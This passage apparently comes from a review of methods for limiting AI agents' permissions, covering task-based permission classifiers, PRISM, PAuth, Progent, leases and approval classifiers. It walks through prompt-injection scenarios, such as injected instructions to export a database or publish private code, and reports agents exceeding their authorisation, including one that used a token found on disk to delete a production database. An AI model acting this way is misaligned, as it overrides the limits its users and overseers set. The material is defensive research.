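The theory is useful for finding combinations that deserve a review, but Parisel reports no test on a real company's agents. The theory deliberately assumes the worst case, in which an agent that can influence another holds all the other's permissions. If most of a company's agents share a ticket queue, the method could produce more warnings than anyone can investigate. Somebody also has to choose the threshold and record which approvals give access to which resources. Cloud logs contain little of this information, and each agent's owner may know only part of it.

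## Can a tool work out the permissions an agent needs from its task?

An agent's next task may differ from its earlier ones, but it usually arrives as text, so software can read it and set the agent's permissions before work begins. Companies rarely do this for employees, because someone would have to change their access for every task. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that this is practical for agents, since a model can read a task and choose permissions in about a second or less.

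A company that instead writes the limits into the agent's prompt has to rely on the agent to respect them, and agents often don't. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks and found that they exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of cases. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adds that users can give wrong instructions, attackers can inject new ones, and auditors have trouble checking either. It proposes turning plain-language instructions into structured rules that access controls can enforce.

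### Levels of narrowing

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the total of the March sales spreadsheet to Alice, a business partner. A system could narrow the agent's access at several levels.

| Level | What the system limits | Limit for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | The tools the agent can find and use | A spreadsheet tool and an email tool, but no payment tool |
| Calls | The operations it can perform with a tool | Reading a spreadsheet, but not deleting one |
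| Arguments | The values it can put in a call | The March file and Alice's address |
| Data returned | The part of a result that reaches the agent | The total, without customers' names |
| Delegation | The access it can pass to another agent | A helper that checks the sum can't send email |

Hiding a tool is simple, and it works even if an attacker takes control of the agent, provided the agent has no other way to reach the service. But this agent needs an email tool, and only a limit on the tool's arguments stops it from emailing anyone other than Alice.

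For delegation, *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a rule under which access can only shrink. Each agent has a set of permitted resources *R*, action types *A* and data classes *D*, and a list *X* of actions it must not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the result is

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

If the main agent may read the sales and payroll folders, and its helper may read sales and marketing, the helper can read only sales while working for the main agent. It must also obey both agents' lists of forbidden combinations.

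Somebody still has to choose limits that suit the work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to choose such limits when it delegates. In one case, a main agent had to judge a disputed boundary and gave the satellite images, the survey measurements and the legal definition to separate helpers. The trained model gave the helpers fewer tools and narrower folder access than the untrained model did, and still completed the task. An error rate can't be estimated from this one case.

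### Noyan's experiment with 600 tasks

Noyan measured how well software can choose an agent's permissions from the task alone. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

1. The permission is within a fixed ceiling for the user's department.
2. A classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories, reads the task and predicts that the task needs the permission.
3. The permission does not complete a forbidden combination. For example, most departments' agents may not both read a database and send requests to websites.

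The test data consist of 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task has a label listing the fewest permissions it needs, chosen from a set of 15 that includes reading a database and sending external email. A language model generated the tasks and labels, and an independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the model's.

Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the remaining 100. Training took about 14 minutes. Noyan compared the model with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model given the list of permissions and six examples in its prompt, and with a simple method based on word frequencies.

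| Result on 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an over-grant | 23% | 42% | 33% |
| Tasks with an under-grant | 21% | 11% | 43% |
| Precision | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.765 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. The small model granted less unneeded access than Haiku but left more tasks unable to finish. With only 100 test tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for under-grants run from about 14% to 30% for the small model and 6% to 19% for Haiku.

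More capable models also make both kinds of error. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models tested on a benchmark called AuthBench withheld permissions that tasks needed and granted others that were unnecessary.

### What the 84.4% figure measures

Counting permissions treats a database and a public web page alike, so Noyan gives each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have 2 and three have 1, which adds up to 31. The measure compares the weight an agent still holds with the 31 it would hold if it had everything:

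share removed = (31 − weight still granted) / 31

An agent with just two of the riskiest permissions would have a total weight of 6, a reduction of about 81%. In the test, the department ceilings alone reduced the average weight by 27.9%, to 22.35. Adding the classifier brought the total reduction to 84.4%, leaving an average weight of 4.85.

This is good evidence that tasks need far less access than departments do. However, the score also rises when a system removes permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier alone scored 84.2%, and adding the ceilings gained the other 0.2 points only by removing needed permissions from two tasks. This increased the share of tasks that lacked a permission they needed from 21% to 23%.

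The score can't get much higher without removing access the tasks need. The classifier alone left access with a weight of 4.89, of which 0.53 was over-grants, so the tasks needed at least 4.36. A perfect system would therefore remove no more than about 86%.

### Would it be good enough to use?

Before the experiment, Noyan set a deployment standard of under-grants on fewer than 10% of tasks and a precision of at least 0.90. Both models give a confidence value for each permission, and the system grants those above a threshold. Noyan tried six settings, four of which required higher confidence for riskier permissions.

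| Thresholds for high, medium and low risk | Under-grants, RoBERTa | Precision, RoBERTa | Under-grants, Haiku | Precision, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 22% | 0.898 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 27% | 0.941 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 21% | 0.897 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 18% | 0.885 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 16% | 0.832 | 10% | 0.697 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 21% | 0.915 | 14% | 0.865 |

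None of the 12 results met the standard. RoBERTa reached the required precision twice, but no setting of either model got under-grants below 10%. Haiku came closest, at exactly 10%, with a precision of only 0.697. Noyan also tried replacing the classifier's decisions about external email with a fixed list. That raised RoBERTa's precision to 0.940, but 18% of tasks still had an under-grant.

If a company's agents do 1,000 tasks a day, an under-grant rate of 21% leaves 210 tasks without a permission they need. If a person spends five minutes on each, that is 17.5 hours of work a day. Haiku's 11% would mean 110 tasks and about nine hours. People who handle that many requests may start approving them without reading them, which would bring back the over-grants. The company could avoid the interruptions by having the system log the requests it would have refused and let them through, but the agents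 would then keep their excess access.

Under-grants are also likely to increase as tasks get more complicated. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o could judge whether each tool an agent requested suited its task. On the researchers' own test tasks, the model approved 99% of the needed tools when a task needed one tool, 82% when it needed two and 57% when it needed three. A task can fail if it lacks any one of its tools, and the combined rate of under-granting reached 78% for three-tool tasks.

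The wording of the tasks explains part of this. El Helou and colleagues had instructed the model that wrote their tasks not to ask for tools directly. On a public dataset whose tasks often read like a list of actions, GPT-4o approved 86% of the needed tools even when a task required three. Newer models would probably do better on both kinds of task, but a user who describes a goal will still provide less information than one who lists the steps.

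### PRISM: taking a tool away to see if the task still works

A label that says a task needs a certain tool could be wrong. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, test the need directly by removing the tool and having the agent try the task. They run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that returns to its starting state after each run. For a given task,

necessity of a tool = chance of success with it − chance of success without it

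In one example, an agent has to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It has 47 tools, including a command line, which it used to search the logs in 31% of runs. A system that learned permissions from those runs would probably let the agent keep the command line. Without it, the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage and succeeded about as often. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%, and removing the one that creates bug reports cut it to 8%.

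Testing every combination of 47 tools would take about 140 trillion runs. PRISM instead makes 512 runs per benchmark and trains a model to predict whether the agent would succeed with other combinations. It chooses runs where the model is uncertain, where high-risk tools are available, and where many tools are missing. The model was 88.7% accurate when one or two tools were missing and 81.4% accurate when most were.

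PRISM then groups tasks into roles. With too few roles, each one needs many tools, but too many roles would be hard for an administrator to review. PRISM stops adding roles when more would bring little benefit, which resulted in an average of 6.7 roles. It also produces several versions of each role for an administrator to choose from.

When a new task arrives, PRISM uses a separate model to pick a role from the task's text alone. If the choice is uncertain, PRISM grants the tools that the two most likely roles share and prompts the user before adding the others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions. The model picked the right role 94.6% of the time.

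Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three public benchmarks. The blast radius in the table is the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after taking over the most useful starting point.

| Method | Tasks completed | Tools available | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| Roles based on records of past calls | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| Hand-written policies in a system called Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
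| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

PRISM removed more than three-quarters of the tools, and agents still completed almost as many tasks. Roles based on past calls left agents with twice as many tools as PRISM did, but agents completed fewer tasks because the roles kept frequently used tools and dropped rare but necessary ones. In 486 prompt-injection tests, an agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 6.1% of cases with PRISM and 58.2% with all tools available.

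These results depend on how closely the sandbox matches the real system. The agent could do without the command line only because cloud storage held copies of the logs. If the company's real logs aren't copied there, removing the command line would stop the work. A tool can also look unnecessary if the agent fails at a task with or without it, and about a fifth of the tasks failed even with every tool available. The paper describes no separate set of unseen tasks for the main test, so success on new kinds of work could be lower.

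### PAuth: authorising a particular payment

PRISM selects which tools an agent gets but doesn't limit what the agent can do with them. An agent with a payment tool could still pay the wrong person. OAuth generally has the same weakness, because its permissions, called scopes, can let an agent make transfers without restricting the amount or recipient.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth that authorises a particular operation together with its arguments. They give the example of a user who tells an agent: if the balance on my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account. PAuth would handle the task as follows:

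1. The user signs the text of the task so that the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the one call that the bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to the user's Citi card for a quarter of the balance, and only if the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record of the value and how Citi produced it.
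4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by four and makes the transfer.

If an attacker makes the agent request $301, or send the $300 to John, the request doesn't match and Chase asks the user about it. An ordinary transfer scope would allow both requests, and so would a narrower one, such as transfers up to $500.

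OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension can include exact amounts and recipients. But in this example nobody knows the amount until Citi returns the balance, so the user would have to approve the transfer separately. Of the 100 tasks in the researchers' test, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five, so approving each call would become tedious.

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues adapted tasks from an existing benchmark, added some shopping tasks, and rewrote vague tasks to include every necessary detail. PAuth let all 100 of the fully specified tasks run without asking the user a question, compared with 71 under the original wording. It asked the user before allowing any of the 634 calls that did not belong to a task, such as payments with a changed amount or recipient. A user who approved such a request would still let the call through.

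A system that asked about every call would also have stopped all 634 unwanted calls, so the result is impressive mainly because PAuth asked no questions during the fully specified tasks. The researchers wrote both the tasks and the unwanted calls, and real requests and attacks will be messier. The main technical risk is that a bank's model mistranslates the task. Sharma and colleagues expect most such mistakes to cause an extra question, because an incorrect rule is unlikely to match an attacker's exact payment.

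Each service that adopts PAuth has to run a language model, at an average cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the tests. The service also has to see the text of the task, so a user who mentions a medical bill when asking for a payment would reveal it to the bank.

### Vague tasks and needs that appear later

The 29 tasks that PAuth couldn't run without asking the user a question show how much people leave out. In one, the user asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in another message. The rewritten task gives her name, her email address and two channels. PAuth doesn't guess missing details, which makes it safe when a task is vague but means it has to interrupt the user.

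A task can also seem clear but be misinterpreted. In another test task, the agent must refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". PAuth's rule finds a recent incoming payment of 10.00 and allows a refund to its sender. If a stranger has also sent 10.00, the rule could select the stranger's payment, because it doesn't check whether the sender is the user's friend.

An agent can fill in some details before the user approves a task. Suppose the user wants to send the balance to the third address in a contacts file. The agent could read the file, put the address in the task and highlight it for the user to check. The agent then doesn't have to ask about the address later, but this relies on the user to notice if someone has planted a false address in the file.

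Because an agent can often reach a goal in several ways, exactly the right permissions for one plan may still be more than another would need. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest looking first for a plan *p* that does the job well enough and satisfies

*A*(*p*) ⊆ *G*

where *A*(*p*) is the set of permissions the plan requires and *G* is what the agent already has. The system should ask for more access only if no such plan exists. Someone still has to decide what counts as well enough, and a plan that needs fewer permissions may be slower or cost more.

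Some permissions can't be in the plan because the agent discovers that it needs them during the work. An agent that has to repair a failing build may not know which repository contains the fault until it has read the error messages. PAuth can handle conditions that the user states in advance, such as a minimum balance, but not a repair that nobody has identified yet. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting enough access to explore, then asking for what the repair requires. This requires a way to change permissions during a task, which the next section covers.

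### Manipulated task descriptions

Outside material can't influence an agent's permissions if they are set before the agent reads it. This protection fails if an attacker can influence the task itself. For example, a company might have an agent turn customer emails into tasks for other agents. A malicious email could add a request to export the customer database to one of those tasks, and the classifier would correctly label the task as needing database access.

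Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much in such a case. All 600 test tasks were legitimate. In the worst case, an attacker could obtain every permission the department's ceiling allows. In the experiment, the ceilings left an average weight of 22.35, more than four times the 4.85 left when the classifier worked normally.

Forbidding certain combinations of permissions made no difference when RoBERTa chose the permissions, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without a classifier, the rule reduced the permission ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but it also blocked between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission in the pair, but the rule had already removed it because the department was allowed both. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only after the agent has used the first, but has not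 tested this.

It is safer to make sure the text comes from the user. PAuth does this with a signature, and El Helou and colleagues have a trusted program record the request before the agent sees it. Neither method helps if the user pastes in a malicious document without reading it. An attacker can also misuse the access that a legitimate task requires, which is why most successful attacks on PRISM involved tasks that required write access.

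Agents need limits even when no one is attacking them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* found that ordinary work pressures led agents to overstep more than malicious instructions did. Task scoping can stop an agent from taking a shortcut that requires a tool it wasn't given, whatever prompted the attempt.

### Services that offer only broad permissions

Even if a system works out exactly what a task needs, the service may not offer a permission that narrow. In Xu's example, listing account summaries in Google Analytics takes one operation, but the narrowest permission that allows it covers 73.

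The 15 permissions in Noyan's experiment were also too broad. Three of them, for reading databases, email and an internal wiki, accounted for 58% of the small model's over-grants. One permission covered every database, whether it contained product names or salaries. Noyan concludes that splitting up such permissions would now help more than improving the classifier.

Limits can also get lost when one system passes them to another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential that the system issues says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver a message to Bob as well. To prevent this, the operations that the credentials and checks really allow must all be ones that the user approved:

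allowed in practice ⊆ approved by the user

If the service can't check the recipient, something in front of it has to. Sharma and colleagues suggest a proxy that holds the broad OAuth token, compares each call with the task and forwards only those that match. The agent never receives the token, but the proxy, like Repokid, becomes a powerful identity that an attacker could take over.

Changing the OAuth standard would be a more lasting solution. *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft for the IETF, which sets internet standards, notes that OAuth can describe what a program may do but not the task that access is for. The draft proposes a record of the approved task, which a server would use to issue access. That record would not check individual actions, so the draft calls for separate checks when an agent's actions could have serious consequences.

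### No agreed way to compare systems

The published results don't show whether PRISM is better than Noyan's classifier, or whether either gives a company more protection than PAuth, because the researchers used different tasks and measured different things.

| Study | Main measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan | Risk-weighted permissions removed | Whether the task needed them |
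| Luo and colleagues | Tools available and blast radius | Which arguments each tool accepts |
| Sharma and colleagues | Unwanted calls that lead to a question | Whether the user gives the right answer |
| *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* | Tasks in which an agent oversteps | Excess access that it did not use |
| Zhang and colleagues | Extra tool calls and private data read | How sensitive the data are |

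Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in the last row, which is that their measure of private data counts a bank record the same as a shopping preference. Noyan's weights address this, but another researcher might choose different ones.

Weights can't settle every comparison either. Xu scored pairs of incomparable permissions, such as the two for BigQuery, on four measures: the number of operations allowed, how many of them change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include administrative functions. In 28.7% of the Google pairs, one permission was smaller on one measure but larger on another. Xu recommends reporting all four measures.

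Some tests also leave out the hardest step, which is working out the permissions from the task. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) supplies the permitted actions and resources for each task, and a service checks the agent's requests against them, so the test can show only whether the service enforces those limits. Confusingly, Sharma and colleagues' AuthBench is a different benchmark from the AuthBench on which frontier models made both kinds of error.

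A fair comparison would run every system on the same tasks, including vague and malicious ones, and report each system's over-grants, under-grants, completed tasks and questions to the user. Otherwise a system can look better on one measure by doing worse on an unreported one. Zhou and Zhang also want tests to examine what an agent could have done with its access as well as what it did, because an agent that behaves well in a test may still hold permissions that an attacker could use.

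## How can permissions be kept current as an agent's work changes?

The permissions an agent needs can change during a task. An agent repairing a failing build may trace the fault to a repository that nobody mentioned and need access to it. Once it has pushed the fix, it no longer needs any write access. Its needs change again with the next task. Over months, the company may also change the agent's model, tools or duties, or the person responsible for it.

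| Rate of change | Events that should trigger a review | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Within a task | The agent needs a new resource, reads confidential or untrusted material, or fails several requests in a row; someone withdraws an approval | Whether the task justifies the access, and whether it is safe given what the agent has already read |
| Between tasks | A new instruction, a different user or the end of a session | Whether any access from the last task should remain |
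| Over months | A new model, tool version, duty or owner; new operations from a provider; the agent's retirement | Whether the fixed limits, labels and classifiers still match the work |

Events within a task happen too often for people to review them all, so software has to handle most of them. Slow changes are rare enough for people to review, but they are easy to miss because the agent usually keeps working.

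### Access that expires

A lease is a permission that expires after a set time. A system can issue one just in time, when the agent reaches the step that needs it, and nobody has to remember to remove the access afterwards. For example, Parkinson and colleagues point out that a GitHub App, a type of integration with its own identity, can obtain a token that expires after an hour and is limited to named repositories and permissions. If an agent finishes its repair in 12 minutes, the token remains valid for another 48 minutes unless the company revokes it.

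A lease would probably have helped PocketOS, because the token its agent found on disk would have expired long before the agent used it. But a lease offers little protection against misuse while it is still valid, since the agent needed only nine seconds to delete the production database.

A lease can also expire halfway through a task, such as a software release. Renewing it automatically while the agent is running avoids the interruption but turns the lease back into a standing permission. It is safer to renew it only if the task is still open and still needs the access.

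### Approval prompts

When an agent needs something outside its current permissions, it usually asks the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, a figure that is often cited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment in the later article is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own code, but that doesn't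 easily explain the decline within a session.

Users also write rules to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules cover any command that starts Python, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can. The rules stay in place after the task they were written for, so a user who is tired of approving single actions can end up granting a broad standing permission.

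Anthropic now has a classifier approve or block most actions by default on its individual and team plans. It blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. On real work, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped. The 95% confidence interval for that 17% is wide, from about 9% to 30%, because the sample was so small.

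In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

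The classifier checks actions but doesn't change the agent's credentials. If the agent holds an administrator's key, an action the classifier misses can do anything the key allows. Leases complement classifiers because they reduce what a missed action can access.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a control system that can allow an action, refuse it, or defer it when the right decision is unclear. For example, if an agent tries to replace a credential outside the usual maintenance window, the system can hold the request until it has more information. AARM is a specification for others to build, and any implementation would still need enough reviewers to handle the deferred actions.

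Asking users fewer, broader questions may work better than asking about every action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of the rejected plans may be unsafe and others just poor, but the difference suggests that people read plans. Zhou and Zhang propose reusing an approval for later calls that carry out the same decision, as long as its conditions still hold.

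### Progent's rule for changing a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of approval requests by applying narrower policies automatically and requiring approval only for broader ones. A Progent policy lists the tool calls an agent may make, with limits on their arguments, and blocks everything else.

In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says. The initial policy lets the agent search for that email and nothing else. A language model proposes changes to the policy as the agent learns more.

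| What the agent has just read | Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The email, which asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Broader, so it needs approval |
| The user's Slack name, alice | Allow Slack messages only to alice | Narrower, so Progent applies it |
| Recent emails, one of which contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox | Allow sending email, if the attack fools the model | Broader, so the approver can refuse |

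The model doesn't decide whether its own proposal is broader. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, looks for a tool call that the new policy *P*′ would allow and the old policy *P* would not. Progent applies the change without approval only if there is no such call:

allowed(*P*′) ⊆ allowed(*P*)

IAM-PolicyRefiner must meet the same condition when it tightens an AWS policy. Under this condition, replacing one permission with another counts as broadening, even if the new policy is shorter. An injected instruction therefore can't add a permission without the approver's consent.

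On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence. The initial policy alone reduced this to 2.5%. Allowing policy updates reduced it to 1.0%, even though the system automatically approved every request to broaden the policy, presumably because updates that narrowed the policy blocked some attacks. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each broader one, no attacks succeeded.

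Only 6% of the proposed updates needed approval. Users might read these requests more carefully than Claude Code's more frequent prompts, but the experiment didn't test that. The result of zero attacks depended on a careful reviewer, but most of Anthropic's testers missed a clearly dangerous command.

Automatic narrowing has risks. If the model removes access that the agent will need later, it creates an under-grant, and restoring the access requires approval. An attacker could also exploit the narrowing in the Slack example by changing the directory to list the user as eve. Progent would restrict messages to eve and apply the change automatically, because the previous policy allowed messages to anyone. Shi and colleagues acknowledge more generally that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs.

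### Elastic least privilege

Progent handles any broader policy with the same kind of question, whether the policy adds one harmless file or every private repository. Parkinson and colleagues propose assigning a penalty to extra access, so that an agent can compare plans by how much privilege they need. They call this elastic least privilege because an agent's permissions expand during a task and then return to a small starting set.

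They illustrate it with a coding assistant whose user maintains one public GitHub repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always holds | Reading issues in the two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can obtain without a change of policy | Reading and writing all 50 repositories, and opening pull requests |
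| Ceiling | Actions and combinations that no budget can buy | Deletion, administrative changes and one dangerous combination |
| Lease | The longest it can hold extra access before asking again | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
| Budget | What it can spend on extra access | Up to 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute |

An agent is dangerous when it combines untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out or change something outside. It could follow an attacker's instructions to publish private code. A session keeps each property even after the agent gives up the access that introduced it, because the agent may still have the data in its context.

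Each kind of access has a weight *w*: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The maximum lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight. The price also depends on how close the session is to the ceiling. If φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has, the multiplier is

*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 for a session with one of the three properties and 3 for a session with two. With all three, the multiplier would be infinite, so the system refuses the request.

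Repeated requests raise the price too. Each grant has a factor *h*, which is 1 if there have been no earlier requests. Otherwise,

*h* = 1 + 0.25 × the sum of 2^(−*m*/30) over all earlier requests

where *m* is the number of minutes since each one. The total cost per minute is then

*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

with one term for each extra grant the agent holds.

Suppose the user asks the agent at minute 40 to fix a failing build in the public repository. The session already has untrusted input, because anyone can post an issue in that repository. The agent first asks to read the code, which uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later, it has found the fault and asks for write access. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, so the multiplier rises to 3. The earlier request makes *h* for the new grant 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 1.22.

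| Minutes | Extra access | Cost per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |

The agent finishes at minute 52 and gives up both grants, having used about 93 units. If it had requested read and write access at the start and kept both for 20 minutes, it would have used 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. It also has write access for only six minutes, instead of 20.

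At minute 90, the agent starts a new task in the other public repository and reads an issue containing an attacker's instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92, it asks to read another private repository every minute. The multiplier is 3 because the agent has both private data and untrusted input, and the rapid requests raise *h* from 1.16 for the first repository to 2.97 for the eighth. By then, the agent is using 49.3 units a minute.

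The system grants a request only if the remaining budget would last ten minutes at the new rate. At minute 100, a ninth repository would raise the rate to about 59 units a minute. Ten minutes at that rate would use about 588 units, but by the formula the agent has only about 450 left. The system therefore refers this request and the next 21 to the owner, who sees a single request for 22 private repositories during a task that only involves summarising issues. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

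At minute 96 and again at minute 125, the agent also tries to open a pull request, which would let it publish the code. The ceiling blocks both attempts. By the second, the agent has lost access to the private repositories, but the session still counts as having private data.

The agent has still read code from eight private repositories. That code stays private only if the system controls every route out and labels each one correctly. If the agent found another credential on disk, as the PocketOS agent did, it could bypass the ceiling and the budget.

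Elastic least privilege is a proposal that no experiment has tested. Parkinson and colleagues produced the example with a short simulation, using parameters they chose to illustrate the idea. They don't know whether a real agent would choose the cheaper plan. In the earlier experiment by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, notes describing each tool's power mostly delayed the switch to powerful tools instead of preventing it.

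The ceiling would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository after reading public issues. Starting a new session wouldn't help if the new task also needed all three properties, so the owner would have to approve an exception. An attacker could also stop an agent from working by making it waste its budget. That would be a nuisance, but it would alert the owner to a problem.

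In 2004, a group of scientists advising the US government suggested that intelligence staff spend tokens to see riskier documents. Later researchers worried that people would find the decisions tiresome or use up leftover tokens before they expired. An agent can compare how many tokens each option requires without getting tired, but the threat of an audit doesn't deter it, so the system has to enforce the token budget.

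### Permissions that change before the action

A correct approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it, because someone may have revoked the permission or changed the recipient. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes a system that checks again just before an action takes effect.

When the system approves an action, it creates a signed record of the exact action and the conditions that justified it, such as the user's authority and the policy at the time. The agent can use this record only once. A trusted program at the point where the action takes effect then compares the record with current conditions.

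Shu tested the system on 10,302 actions that agents proposed in AgentDojo and changed the conditions after approval. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid.

| What the system checks | Invalid actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Permission at the time of approval | 4,403 (100%) |
| Whether the action has changed | 2,665 (60.5%) |
| Whether the user's authority has changed | 1,719 (39.0%) |
| The full record | 0 |

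All four methods allowed the 5,899 actions that were still valid. The test's design guaranteed that the check at approval would fail, because that check can't detect later changes. The comparison still shows how much a system misses if it checks only the action or only the authority.

The full check did worse on a broader set of tests from other researchers, where it let through 25% of the invalid actions. Some of those tests depended on conditions the record didn't include, such as where data had come from. The check also doesn't stop injected instructions to take actions the agent is allowed to take. In Shu's AgentDojo runs, 1.6% of attacks succeeded with or without it.

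The further an agent's work has gone, the less a company can stop by revoking a permission. Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking access to a data source prevents future reads but leaves the agent with any copies it has made. If the agent has submitted a request, only the service that received it may be able to cancel it. Nobody can recall information that has reached a recipient. A helper agent may also keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, so the company has to revoke the helper's access too.

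Purchases are especially tricky. Suppose a user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent gives two helpers permission to buy one each. The user may get two items even if both helpers stay within their limits. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which a helper must reserve the single purchase before making it.

If the seller's reply then doesn't arrive, the helper can't tell whether the purchase went through. Many services recognise a repeated request by its ID and don't carry it out twice, but an agent that gets no reply may try another shop or split the order, which creates a new ID. The company should therefore keep the purchase reserved until it knows what happened, and not assume revoking the helper's permission has cancelled the order.

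### Revising the rules over months

If an agent asks for the same extra access in task after task, its baseline may be too small. In the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, the system counts these requests and suggests adding the access to the baseline once the agent has requested it in a certain share of recent tasks. It also suggests removing baseline access that the agent hasn't used. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use doesn't prove that the access is safe to hold permanently. It also doesn't fully prove that the agent needs the access, since agents often choose more powerful tools than a task requires.

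*VEPA* automates more of this work. Its authors describe a system in which a language model proposes changes to an agent's rules but ordinary code decides whether to accept them. Another model converts each action into a record with fields such as the recipient and how sensitive the data are. One rule might then refuse any action that sends confidential data outside the company. The system receives feedback on which actions it should have allowed or refused, and it updates the rules as follows:

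1. The language model proposes to add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
2. Fixed checks reject any version that contains an invalid rule or two rules that give opposite answers for the same action.
3. The system replays past cases to see how many mistakes the new version corrects and how many correct decisions it spoils. It tries up to 30 versions and keeps the one that strikes the best balance.
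4. A new rule remains inactive until enough past cases support it. It needs 13 if no case contradicts it, about 32 if one does and about 51 if two do.

Thirteen cases is a low threshold. The researchers chose it so that the median estimate of a rule's error rate would be below 5%. Under their assumptions, a rule with 13 supporting cases and none against still has about a 49% chance of a true error rate above 5%. Cutting that chance to 5% would require 58 supporting cases.

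The researchers tested the system on recorded agent behaviour from three safety benchmarks and gave it feedback on half of the actions. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system allows actions it should refuse or refuses actions it should allow. LiSA, which appears in the table, stores its rules in ordinary language and has a model interpret them.

| Result on the combined benchmarks | VEPA | LiSA |
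|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| F1 when 10% of the feedback was wrong | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| F1 with feedback on only 5% of actions | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Correct decisions spoiled by later updates | 3.8% | 8.5% |
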